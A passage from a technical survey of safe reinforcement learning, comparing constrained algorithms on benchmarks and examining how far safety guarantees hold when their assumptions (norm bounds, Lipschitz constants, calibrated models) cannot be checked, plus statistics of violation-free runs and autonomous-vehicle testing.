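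They thought approximation errors prevented CPO from fully satisfying the constraint, and inferred that these environments were harder than those in the original CPO paper. They had tuned every algorithm by hand and cautioned that the results might not show each one's best performance. They also left out CPO's failure predictor. For the two simpler robots, they estimated each update from 30,000 steps, fewer than in the original experiments, which may have made CPO's cost estimates noisier.

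The Lagrangian methods achieved much of their safety by doing less of the task. With the Doggo robot, which has to learn to walk, PPO-Lagrangian's violation score was only 0.021, but its return was zero. CPO's return with Doggo was 55% of PPO's, and it exceeded the budget by slightly more than PPO did.

### Does the ranking still hold?

Later benchmarks still show CPO doing poorly on navigation tasks, but not on tasks with a speed limit. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, tested the algorithms on 20 navigation tasks and on six velocity tasks, in which a simulated body has to move forward quickly without exceeding a speed limit. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, covers eight navigation tasks and the same six velocity tasks. Both used a budget of 25. The table counts the tasks on which an algorithm's average cost after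 training was over budget:

| Benchmark | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, 20 navigation tasks | 12 | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| OmniSafe, 8 navigation tasks | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Ji and colleagues, 6 velocity tasks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OmniSafe, 6 velocity tasks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On navigation, CPO went over budget most often in OmniSafe's results and tied with TRPO-Lagrangian for last place in Ji and colleagues' results. On the velocity tasks, it never went over budget. The Lagrangian methods look less reliable than they did in 2019, when their average violations were close to zero.

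PPO-Lagrangian again earned much less reward than unconstrained PPO, averaging 36% as much on the 20 navigation tasks, compared with 67% for CPO. TRPO-Lagrangian did better in OmniSafe's results, earning slightly more reward than CPO across the eight navigation tasks (8.0 against 7.8) at a lower average cost (29 against 40).

CPO's poor results in 2019 may have been partly due to its implementation. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on the same four navigation tasks. Its average cost was 2.8 times the budget with OpenAI's implementation, 2.5 times with another library's and 1.5 times with their own. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was below the budget with both implementations they tried, so CPO still had the higher cost, but the gap was much smaller with the newer code.

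Spoor and colleagues' more recent comparison, revised in March 2026, leaves out CPO, so it can't show whether CPO still trails the Lagrangian methods. They tested three ways of setting λ for PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with two budgets per task and ten runs for each combination. The average cost near the end of training exceeded the budget in 4 of the 16 combinations with the ordinary update, 7 with PID and 7 with a fixed weight chosen from the earlier search. Some of the excesses were tiny, such as 25.35 against a budget of 25.

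No method was consistently best, and the ranking could change with the budget on the same task. The effect of the budget also varied between tasks. When Spoor and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 25, the average return with the ordinary update rose from 6.6 to 22.8 on a goal-reaching task but barely changed on a circle-driving task. They therefore recommend testing algorithms at several budgets.

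These results don't show that damping fails, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with K_P = 0.0001 and no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues had used K_P values of 0.25 and 1. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the coefficients are not directly comparable, but such a small proportional term probably provided little damping.

The average cost can also be within budget when some runs are not. On one velocity task with a budget of 25, PID had an average cost of 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28.3. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread this wide means at least one of the ten runs ended over budget.

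### Violations during training

Most of these results describe the agent at or near the end of training. Spoor and colleagues averaged their results over the last 5% of 35 million training steps, which leaves out the first 33 million.

The cost rates from Safety Gym do cover the whole of training, and the Lagrangian methods also did better than CPO on this measure. However, a cost rate can favour an oscillating run over a steady one. Over the first nine updates of the car example, the ordinary rule gives an average cost of 22.8, which is within budget because a later period of excessive caution offsets three violations. With the proportional term, the average is 27.8. But adding up only the excess over the budget, as Stooke and colleagues did, gives a total of 65 for the ordinary rule and 30 for the proportional version.

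Which measure is better depends on the harm. If each unsafe step wears down a machine by the same amount, total cost is the better measure. But a low average doesn't show that a machine is safe if a few very bad episodes could destroy it.

Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost fluctuated more during training than CPO's, with more results far above and far below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian can therefore have the safer final policy on a task and still produce more extreme violations during training. Adding a PID controller reduced the share of strongly unsafe results.

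OmniSafe's *Case Study* reports the same pattern on four tasks with five runs each. PPO-Lagrangian's cost had large swings and high peaks, and PID made the peaks markedly smaller. However, the study's plots exclude data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so they may omit the worst violations.

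## What is a guarantee worth when its assumptions cannot be checked?

The proof that SafeOpt is safe applies only if the algorithm's error bars are wide enough, and for years the people who used SafeOpt made them narrower than the proof requires. Fiedler and colleagues looked at how earlier work had set β, the multiplier that determines the width of the error bars. As far as they could tell, every implementation had replaced the proved value with a heuristic, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. Turchetta and colleagues, for example, used 2 for SafeMDP.

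A multiplier of 2 is a natural choice for a single setting and a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process itself, because a Gaussian variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time. SafeOpt's theorem concerns a fixed function, so the only randomness comes from measurement noise. The theorem's error bars also have to hold for all settings in all rounds. For a function with a norm of 10, the proved multiplier is more than 10.

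### Error bars that are too narrow

To find out how often a multiplier of 2 fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process to each data set, and checked whether the error bars contained the whole function. The error bars failed on an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

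That standard deviation is close to the largest possible, which is about 4,450 for counts between 0 and 10,000 that average 2,727. Counts reach that maximum only if each one is either 0 or 10,000, so the functions probably fell largely into two groups, one for which the error bars failed on most data sets and one for which they rarely failed. A user has only one function and does not know which group it belongs to. Collecting a fresh data set would not help much, because the failures depend more on the function than on the noise.

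An error bar can fail without causing an accident. According to the paper, the measurements covered only a quarter of the range that was checked, so many failures may have occurred far from any data. SafeOpt relies on its error bars only at settings it has already certified, and uses the Lipschitz constant to certify others.

Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself with β = 2. They picked one function, set the threshold so that part of the range was unsafe, and started 10,000 runs from random safe settings. In 2,862 runs (28.62%), the algorithm tried at least one unsafe setting. This is an extreme case, since the rate matches the highest among the 100 functions in their wider comparison, which averaged 3.95%.

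Fiedler and colleagues concede that constants like these have worked on real systems, including robots. But they object that SafeOpt is meant for problems with a hard safety requirement, where even the first unsafe trial is unacceptable. Finding a good β by trial and error involves the very trials SafeOpt is meant to prevent. A constant that worked on one robot also doesn't guarantee safety on the next, whose function may belong to the other group. They conclude that SafeOpt, as people use it, produces "cautious" behaviour and does not enforce a hard constraint.

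Some users may need only cautious exploration, without a guarantee. If a crash only wastes an experiment, Fiedler and colleagues recommend algorithms designed to tolerate a few crashes, which can explore more aggressively and may find better policies. Their criticism applies to users who choose SafeOpt for its theorem but run a version the theorem does not cover.

### A wrong norm bound

Even with the proved formula for β, the user must still supply the norm bound B. Fiedler and colleagues repeated the single-function test with this formula but set B to 2.5 instead of 10, and 1,338 of the 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting. If the assumptions had been true, the chosen δ of 0.01 would have allowed at most about 100.

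Their comparison over all 100 functions, with 20 rounds per run, shows the drawbacks of each choice. The last column gives the value of the setting the algorithm recommended at the end, on a scale where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the best possible value.

| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
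| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (exact) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The theorem limits the rate of unsafe runs to 1% for each function separately. With B = 2.5, the rate on the worst function was more than thirteen times that limit. The average rate across functions was only 0.86%, so someone who saw only the average could conclude that the guarantee had held.

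The row for the exact norm shows the opposite problem. The theorem allowed up to 10,000 unsafe runs out of the million, and there were none. The proved error bars were therefore much wider than these functions needed, which is also why exploration so often failed to start. How far a user could safely narrow them depends on the function.

The assumption would be easier to accept if engineers could work out B. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. Some descriptions give only lower bounds, while safety needs an upper bound. Others show that the norm penalises rapid oscillation, which helps intuition but is not enough for a user to choose between 5 and 500. Without a sense of scale, the user cannot even choose a deliberately cautious value.

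The kernel is another assumption. It includes a length scale, the distance over which the function's values remain closely related. With the common squared exponential kernel, the function may have no finite norm if the length scale is wrong, so no value of B would be valid. When Fiedler and colleagues used a different kernel with a length scale four times too long, SafeOpt again tried unsafe settings.

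### Three repairs

*Computing the width.* Fiedler and colleagues' first repair, Real-β-SafeOpt, is the original algorithm with a β that a computer can calculate from the data after each measurement, so nobody has to replace it with a constant. On the function on which 2,862 runs had been unsafe, Real-β-SafeOpt had no unsafe runs. However, they gave it the exact norm, which they knew because they had constructed the function. Real-β-SafeOpt makes the code match the theorem again, but the user must still supply B and everything else the theorem assumes.

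LoSBO, their second repair, removes the norm. It certifies new settings using single measurements together with the constant L and the largest possible noise, E. If L and E are high enough, every setting it certifies is safe, so LoSBO has no δ and users can adjust β freely.

LoSBO does need the noise to have a firm upper limit, which Gaussian noise lacks. If the noise is Gaussian and the user sets E to two standard deviations, each measurement has about a 2.3% chance of being too high by more than E, and the chance of this happening at least once in 20 measurements is about 37%. With E at four standard deviations, the chance over 20 measurements falls to 0.06%. Such a measurement does not always lead to an unsafe trial, but the proof no longer applies. In their own tests, Fiedler and colleagues used bounded noise and set E to twice the true limit. They did this to avoid false alarms, because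 a safe setting close to the threshold can produce a measurement below it.

LoSBO's perfect record in the table does not test the assumption about L. Fiedler and colleagues computed L by evaluating each function on a fine grid, including unsafe regions, and adding 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. They later tested LoSBO with wrong kernels and length scales, which cannot affect its safety, but not with a wrong L.

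An agent cannot safely estimate L from its own data either. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating L requires evaluating the function, and those evaluations must already be safe. The agent would therefore measure slopes only inside the region it has certified, but the steepest slope may lie at the edge of the safe region or beyond it.

*Safe Exploration in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* gives an example of how sharp that edge can be. Suppose a controller parameter *a* multiplies a machine's distance from its resting position at every time step. With *a* = 0.9999 the machine slowly settles, and with *a* = 1.0001 it drifts away. After 100,000 steps, the distance has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting value in the first case and grown to about 22,000 times that value in the second. Measurements at smaller values of *a*, where performance changes gradually, would not reveal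 this abrupt change.

The constant therefore has to come from elsewhere. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and say that practitioners must judge the assumption case by case. A simulation can include crashes, so it can reveal steep slopes that are absent from safe data. But the user has to trust that the simulator is accurate where the real machine fails, because checking it there would require making the machine fail.

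*Safe Exploration in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* still uses a bound B on the norm but replaces the user's guess with an estimate. In each round, the method generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise. It discards those with the largest norms (about 78 at the experiments' settings) and uses the largest remaining norm as B. As measurements accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate tightens. A neural network also predicts the norm and can raise the estimate, but the proof does not rely on it.

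The theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence in the random draw, that the estimate is high enough with a probability of at least 0.9. If it is, the error bars hold with a probability of at least 0.99. The guaranteed probability of safety is therefore 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, well below SafeOpt's 0.99. A user can ask for more certainty, but this requires a larger B, which slows exploration.

The method also requires the true function's norm to behave like another draw from the distribution of the random functions' norms. If the true function has a cliff in an unexplored region and the random functions rarely have cliffs, the estimate may be too low. The paper acknowledges that the true function is fixed and that nobody can sample from the process that produced it, so the assumption amounts to a prior belief about which functions are likely. The paper argues that SafeOpt's guess of B is also prior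 knowledge, and that this guess never improves with data.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice, far less often than the theorem allows. But these functions were generated in much the same way as the method's own random functions, so the assumption was likely to hold. The harder tests started with policies trained in six simulated environments and then changed the conditions, for instance by adding wind to a lunar lander. The method improved every policy without a violation, while SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm often crashed the lander. The method also tuned two parameters of a controller for a real pendulum in 30 experiments, all safe.

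*Safe Exploration in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* also criticises LoSBO, arguing that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm. That is true if both must be estimated from data. But an engineer can relate a Lipschitz constant to something physical, such as how much a robot's tracking error can change when a gain rises by 1%, and colleagues can dispute the figure. The norm has no comparable meaning outside the mathematics. LoSBO also assumes less about the function than SafeOpt, which needs a bound on the norm as well as the Lipschitz constant.

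### Theorems for one algorithm, results from another

Algorithms that learn with neural networks have a wider gap between theorem and code. The theorems for SOOPER, ActSafe and SBSRL all rely on a calibrated model, but the largest experiments used neural networks instead:

| Algorithm | Version in the theorem | Version in the largest experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Calibrated model, with an uncertainty penalty λ given by a formula | Group of neural networks, with λ as an adjustable setting |
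| ActSafe | Highest cost in any environment that fits the data | Group of neural networks, with a tuned penalty on their disagreement |
| SBSRL | Enough sampled environments that one is almost correct | Neural networks, with far fewer samples than the formula requires |

Disagreement between networks is a reasonable warning sign, but it does not put a bound on their error. Five networks trained on data from a car driving on a dry floor may agree closely about how it will brake on a wet patch that looks the same, and all be wrong. Wendl and colleagues report that the uncertainty estimates were reliable in practice and mention that a user can recalibrate a model afterwards. But recalibration compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it tests the error bars only where the agent has data. The theorem requires them to hold for every state and action, including those the agent has never tried.

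SOOPER's penalty λ has the same problem as SafeOpt's β. The value used in the proof can be too cautious for the agent to learn anything, but the proof does not cover lower values. Wendl and colleagues could vary λ without harm because they worked in a simulator. On a real machine, a value that is too low may cause a violation before anyone notices, and a value tuned in simulation is correct only if the simulated errors resemble the real ones.

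SOOPER's code also learns the reward and cost functions, which the main theorem treats as known. Wendl and colleagues sketch how to extend the proof to this case, but the extension also requires calibrated models of both functions and limits on their complexity. The user must therefore justify more assumptions of the kind that was already hardest to check.

ActSafe has similar gaps, which As and colleagues acknowledge. Earlier work showed that some value of the penalty makes the cost estimate pessimistic enough, but they choose the value by tuning. Even their Gaussian-process version takes the highest cost among a number of simulated trajectories instead of searching every environment that fits the data. They also drop the limit on the distance between old and new policies, which does no harm because any policy whose true worst-case cost is within budget is safe.

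Part of ActSafe's observed safety came from a component outside the theorem. To choose a policy, the neural version uses a solver that adds a steep penalty as the estimated cost approaches the budget. The solver has its own guarantee of staying within the constraint, but this requires unbiased estimates of costs and gradients, a condition that As and colleagues acknowledge they cannot formally meet. When they replaced the solver with a Lagrangian method, the agent no longer satisfied the constraint throughout learning.

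In another test, they trained the agent for 300,000 steps in one simulator and then changed the strength of the motors or the damping of the floor. Without the solver and the pessimism, the agent did not always stay safe after the change. These results support the theorem's underlying idea that an agent should treat its own uncertainty as a risk, but not the figure of 1 − δ, since nobody has shown that the networks' error bars satisfy the theorem's conditions.

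VELM, which Yuning Wang and He Zhu introduced in 2024, applies formal verification to a model that the agent has learned. It expresses the model as mathematical formulas, computes which states the agent could reach under them, and uses a safety filter to keep the agent inside the region that passes the check. In experiments, VELM had fewer violations than other safe learning methods. However, the proof covers only the learned formulas, so if they predict that a car stops within one metre and the real car needs two, VELM can correctly verify an action that sends the car into a wall. A hard guarantee would need a model that includes every stopping distance the real car might have, and a limited set of observations cannot establish that a model does so.

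### How much doubt adds to δ

A user who is unsure of the assumptions can still calculate a limit on the chance of a violation. Let q be the user's probability that at least one assumption is false, including the assumption that the code matches the theorem. If all the assumptions are true, the chance of a violation is at most δ. If any is false, the theorem gives no limit, so the chance could be as high as 1. Weighting the two cases gives

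P(violation) ≤ q + (1 − q)δ.

If a user has 20% doubt about the assumptions and δ = 0.01, the limit on the probability of failure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208. Only 0.8 percentage points of that come from δ. Reducing δ to 0.0001 would lower the limit only to 0.20008, and it would also widen the error bars and slow exploration. Halving the doubt would lower the limit to 0.109. This user would therefore benefit far more from checking L or the noise than from a stricter δ.

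The doubts about separate assumptions add up. The probability that at least one is false is never greater than the sum of their individual probabilities, whether or not they are independent. Suppose an engineer has to choose between Real-β-SafeOpt and LoSBO and holds these doubts:

| Assumption | Real-β-SafeOpt | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant is high enough | 10% | 10% |
| Norm bound and kernel are correct | 15% | not needed |
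| Noise is within its stated limits | 2% | 5% |
| Initial safe set is safe | 1% | 1% |
| Total doubt, at most | 28% | 16% |
| δ | 1% | none |
| Limit on the chance of a violation | 28.7% | 16% |

LoSBO does better here, despite its stricter noise assumption, because it does not need the norm bound, which is the assumption the engineer doubts most. An engineer who saw a 20% chance that the noise limit was wrong, and only a 1% chance that the norm bound was, would reach the opposite conclusion.

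The same calculation helps judge whether estimating the norm improves the guarantee. At the experimental settings, the theorem in *Safe Exploration in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* allows a failure probability of up to 1 − 0.99 × 0.891, or about 12%, even if the user has no doubt about its assumptions. SafeOpt with δ = 0.01 has the same limit for a user whose total doubt about its assumptions, including their own guess of the norm, is about 11%. At those settings, estimating the norm gives a better guarantee only to users with more doubt than that about SafeOpt's assumptions.

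For the neural-network versions of SOOPER, ActSafe and SBSRL, the calculation gives no useful limit, because the user knows that the code differs from the algorithm in the theorem, which makes both q and the limit 1. A more modest claim can be useful instead, namely that SOOPER's handover rule keeps the expected cost within budget as long as its forecasts are never too low, whatever produced them. A user can form an opinion about that claim for a particular machine, but only from experience with the machine and the model, because the formula for λ no longer supports that opinion.

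The limit is pessimistic because it assumes that a violation is certain whenever an assumption is false. In the tests by Fiedler and colleagues, a norm bound four times too low led to unsafe trials in 13.38% of runs on the worst function. If the user with 20% doubt expected violations in at most 13.38% of runs when an assumption failed, the limit would fall from 0.208 to 0.2 × 0.1338 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 0.035. But the 13.38% comes from tests of one particular mistake on 100 artificial functions, not from a theorem, and violations could be much more frequent on a real machine whose safety drops abruptly at some unknown point.

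### Combining two kinds of probability

The formula combines two kinds of probability. δ is a frequency. If someone repeated the experiment many times on the same function with fresh noise, at most a fraction δ of the runs would contain a violation. q is a degree of belief, because the true Lipschitz constant is either below the number the user entered or not, and repeating the experiment would not change that. A strict frequentist would object that "a 20% chance that L is too low" has no meaning.

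The combination is still valid for a user who accepts degrees of belief, because SafeOpt's theorem bounds the failure rate by δ for every function that satisfies its assumptions. The average of those failure rates is therefore also at most δ, however the user weights the functions. The user only has to specify the total probability that the true function violates the assumptions.

A guarantee that holds on average over many functions may fail for one of them, as the results for SafeOpt with a norm bound of 2.5 show. The guarantee for the estimated norm also holds on average, because it treats the true function as a random draw. A user who relies on it has to assume that their machine's true function is typical of those the recipe generates.

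The limit also applies only before the run begins. Once the agent has collected data, the probability of a violation in the rest of the run depends on those data and may be higher than δ even if every assumption is true. The data also change the doubt q. If two nearby measurements differ by more than L and the noise limit allow, at least one assumption is false, and the user should stop the run. If the measurements look normal, q should fall only slightly, because they cannot rule out a cliff outside the explored region.

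## What does a run without violations show?

A training run without violations is evidence that an algorithm is safe, whether or not the algorithm has a theorem. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of independent runs. Suppose each run has the same unknown probability p of containing at least one violation. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is then (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

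p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

| Clean independent runs | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Three clean runs are compatible with an algorithm that fails in 63% of runs. SOOPER's five clean runs on the race car are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. An algorithm that fails in one run out of five has a one-in-three chance of completing five clean runs. A user would need 299 clean runs to support a δ of 0.01 by testing alone.

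A best guess of the failure rate can be lower than the upper bound. A user who starts out thinking that every failure rate is equally likely would, after five clean runs, put the probability of a violation in the next run at 1/7, or about 14%. A user who has good reasons to trust the algorithm, independent of those five runs, would put it lower.

Researchers often choose the number of runs to get a stable average score, which takes far fewer runs than showing that violations are rare. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms 20 times on each of eight simulated tasks. The margin of error on the final score fell from about 90% of the mean with two runs to 22% with five, and only slowly after that, so they used ten runs for most of their results. Ten runs may be enough to compare average scores, but ten runs without a violation only bound the failure rate at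 26%. Very small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. On two of the tasks, the margin of error was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to have similar scores.

Faster simulators make larger samples practical. Tomilin and colleagues used the simulator CRAX to complete hundreds of training runs in two weeks on a single graphics processor. Three hundred runs without a violation are therefore a realistic target in simulation, though rarely on a physical robot.

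### Steps, episodes and runs

Episodes within a run are not independent trials of the algorithm, because they all depend on the same early experience and the same sequence of policy updates. Counting episodes instead of runs therefore makes the same record look far stronger than it is. The robot car trains for 10,000 episodes per run, so five clean runs contain 50,000 clean episodes, and treating these as independent would wrongly give 3/50,000, or 0.006%.

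Suppose that in one run out of five, on average, the car learns a bad shortcut and then has a violation in 1% of its episodes, while the other runs have none. The average failure rate is then 0.2% of episodes, 33 times the supposed upper bound. Yet a researcher who makes five runs will see no bad runs about a third of the time.

The policy also changes during a run, so results from early episodes may not hold for later ones. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit. All the algorithms that learned without a model had zero violations in the first 100,000 steps, but only because they had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit. The paper's method learned to run sooner and had up to two violations per 100 episodes. In a car-racing task, PPO-Lagrangian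 had fewer violations than the paper's method because it had learned to stay still.

Episodes are the right unit to count when testing a trained policy that no longer changes, provided the tester draws each starting situation independently. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains each method ten times, uses short tests to pick one saved policy from each run, and then evaluates each chosen policy on 1,000 episodes. If a method completed all 10,000 episodes without a violation, the average failure rate of its ten policies would be below about 0.03%. But ten training runs are only ten trials of the algorithm, so up to 26% of its runs might still produce an unsafe policy. Tests like these also leave out violations that happened during training.

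### Tuning on unsafe runs

The upper bound assumes that the researcher fixed every setting before starting the runs used to calculate it. Suppose an algorithm has a violation in half of its runs, whatever the setting. Any one setting then has a 12.5% chance of producing no violations in three runs. A researcher who tries eight settings, with three runs each, has a 66% chance that at least one setting will produce no violations, and may report that one as safe.

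*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed weights on cost, from 0.3 to 1,000, on a set of training tasks. For one comparison, it then uses the weight with the lowest violation rate among those that do not clearly reduce reward. This is a reasonable way to choose a weight, but the chosen weight's violation rate in these tests is likely to be lower than its true rate, because the selection favors weights that had lucky runs. New runs with the chosen weight give a fair estimate.

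On a real machine, violations during tuning count as violations during learning, and there can be many. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains agents using recovery interventions, tested five values of one setting on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, with ten runs each. Depending on the value, the average number of falls per training run ranged from 168 to 7,738. The 50 runs contained about 113,000 falls, only 1.5% of them at the safest value. Tuning first on another robot, HalfCheetah, would not have found that value, because the safest value for HalfCheetah was a hundred times smaller.

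Violations can also occur before the count begins. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) describes a safety layer that corrects each action and achieved zero violations in its tasks. The layer relies on a model trained beforehand on data from uncorrected random actions. More varied data made the layer work better, even though the model's predictions were less accurate on that data. To get the same result on a real machine, a user would first have to collect such data safely.

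If one algorithm gets a large tuning budget and another only its default settings, a comparison measures tuning effort as much as the quality of the algorithms, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *SB-TRPO* (2025) used default settings for its competitors, apart from a cost limit of zero, but searched for a good value of its own new parameter. It used a single value for all tasks, which limits the advantage. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead tuned the competing methods for as few violations as possible while keeping reasonable behaviour, and listed every configuration it tried.

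*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the tuning budget could materially change the ranking of algorithms. In CRAX, changing one PPO setting raised the reward of three safe algorithms on a pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a competing algorithm, FOCOPS. Safety was less sensitive to tuning. For three of the algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, the safety cost stayed close to its limit across most of the settings that Tomilin and colleagues tried.

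### Averages that hide severe episodes

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) studied how far the worst episodes exceed the cost limit when a constraint applies only to the average. They trained five standard algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, tested each final policy on 100 episodes, and averaged the cost of the worst 10% of episodes, a quantity called conditional value at risk.

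On one goal-reaching task, CPO had an average cost of 19, within the budget of 25. The worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139 and accounted for 73% of the total cost, while the other episodes averaged less than 6. On a pushing task, another algorithm had an average cost of 20, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204 and accounted for practically all of the total. This is close to the hypothetical car that has zero cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth.

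None of the standard algorithms kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget on any of the three navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including ones that penalise the worst episodes directly. On two navigation tasks, the agents stopped earning reward before their worst episodes came within budget. On tasks with a speed limit, several methods controlled the worst episodes and still earned a high reward. Most of these results come from three training runs, and each estimate of the worst tenth uses only ten episodes. The tests also took place after training, so they do not show how bad the worst episodes were during learning.

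An average over training runs can hide a disastrous run in the same way. For the setting with 7,738 falls on average, SafeExplorer reports a standard deviation of 18,532 across ten runs, so a single run probably had most of the falls. One run with about 60,000 falls and nine with fewer than 2,000 each would give roughly these figures.

### Missing hazards and changed conditions

A run without violations in a simulator provides no evidence about hazards that the simulator leaves out. In CRAX's pushing task, for example, the robot incurs a cost if it enters a hazard, but the block it pushes can pass through hazards at no cost. A policy could therefore push the block through every hazard without recording a violation. In a warehouse, where the block might be a heavy crate and the hazard a person, the same behaviour would be dangerous. Tomilin and colleagues also note that their physics engine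 does not yet support certain types of collision between solid objects.

More simulator runs cannot reveal a hazard that the simulator omits. After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate in the simulator is probably below 1%, but the rate on the real machine could be much higher if the omitted hazard is common there. To find such hazards, users have to compare the simulator with the machine, using accident records and physical tests.

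Conditions can also change after a test. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) evaluated agents that had trained with a safety filter. They committed no violations with the filter in place, but every version violated the constraints when the researchers removed it. The violation-free evaluation was therefore good evidence about the agent together with its filter, but not about the agent alone. The filtered agent had also broken a constraint on 0.22% of its training steps, because the researchers had softened the filter's limits to make training more efficient. The best agent trained without a filter broke one on 67% of its steps.

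In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that statistical arguments from accident-free driving assume "invariance in a system and the way it is used". The same assumption applies to any record of past performance. A learning agent breaks it by design, because each update changes its policy.

### How much testing rare harms require

It can take years of testing to demonstrate that a rare harm, such as a fatal crash of a self-driving car, is rare enough. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the zero-failure calculation to miles of driving. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, then n failure-free miles demonstrate that reliability with confidence C = 1 − R^n. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving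 car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, or about 3 divided by the human death rate, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths occur. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

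Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles, reporting that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% lower, with about three compared with 58 expected at the human rate. But Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected over this distance with human drivers, so even zero deaths would fall just short of significance at the 95% level.

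Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and covers only cities without appreciable snowfall. It also averages results over many versions of the software, so it may not describe the latest one. An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggests that results can differ between places. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers overall, but a higher rate than for human drivers in Austin. Waymo's longer record shows 84% fewer crashes with injuries in Austin, which is a different measure.

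These figures are strong evidence that the deployed cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers on the roads they use. But Waymo evaluates each version of its software before releasing it, so the figures are not evidence about safe exploration and don't show how many crashes a car would have if it learned to drive by trial and error on public roads.

### Getting more from each test

If failures are too rare to appear in ordinary tests, a tester can get more information from each episode or choose episodes more cleverly.

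Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, take the first approach. They record N episodes, called scenarios, from a trained policy and note which ones contain a violation. They then fit a barrier certificate, a function that marks the states from which the policy is likely to remain safe. A theorem from control theory turns the sample into a bound on the violation probability ε. If none of the N episodes contains a violation and the certificate has m adjustable parameters, the bound is the value of ε that solves

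Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) = δ, summed over i from 0 to m − 1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of N, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong. With m = 1 the equation becomes (1 − ε)^N = δ, which is the zero-failure calculation. Extra parameters let the certificate fit the sample more closely, so the bound has to be higher. With 1,000 episodes without violations and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.69% for one parameter, 0.92% for two and about 2.4% for eleven. With the extra parameters, the user also learns where the policy is safe. The full theorem also covers samples that contain some violations, but the bound is then higher.

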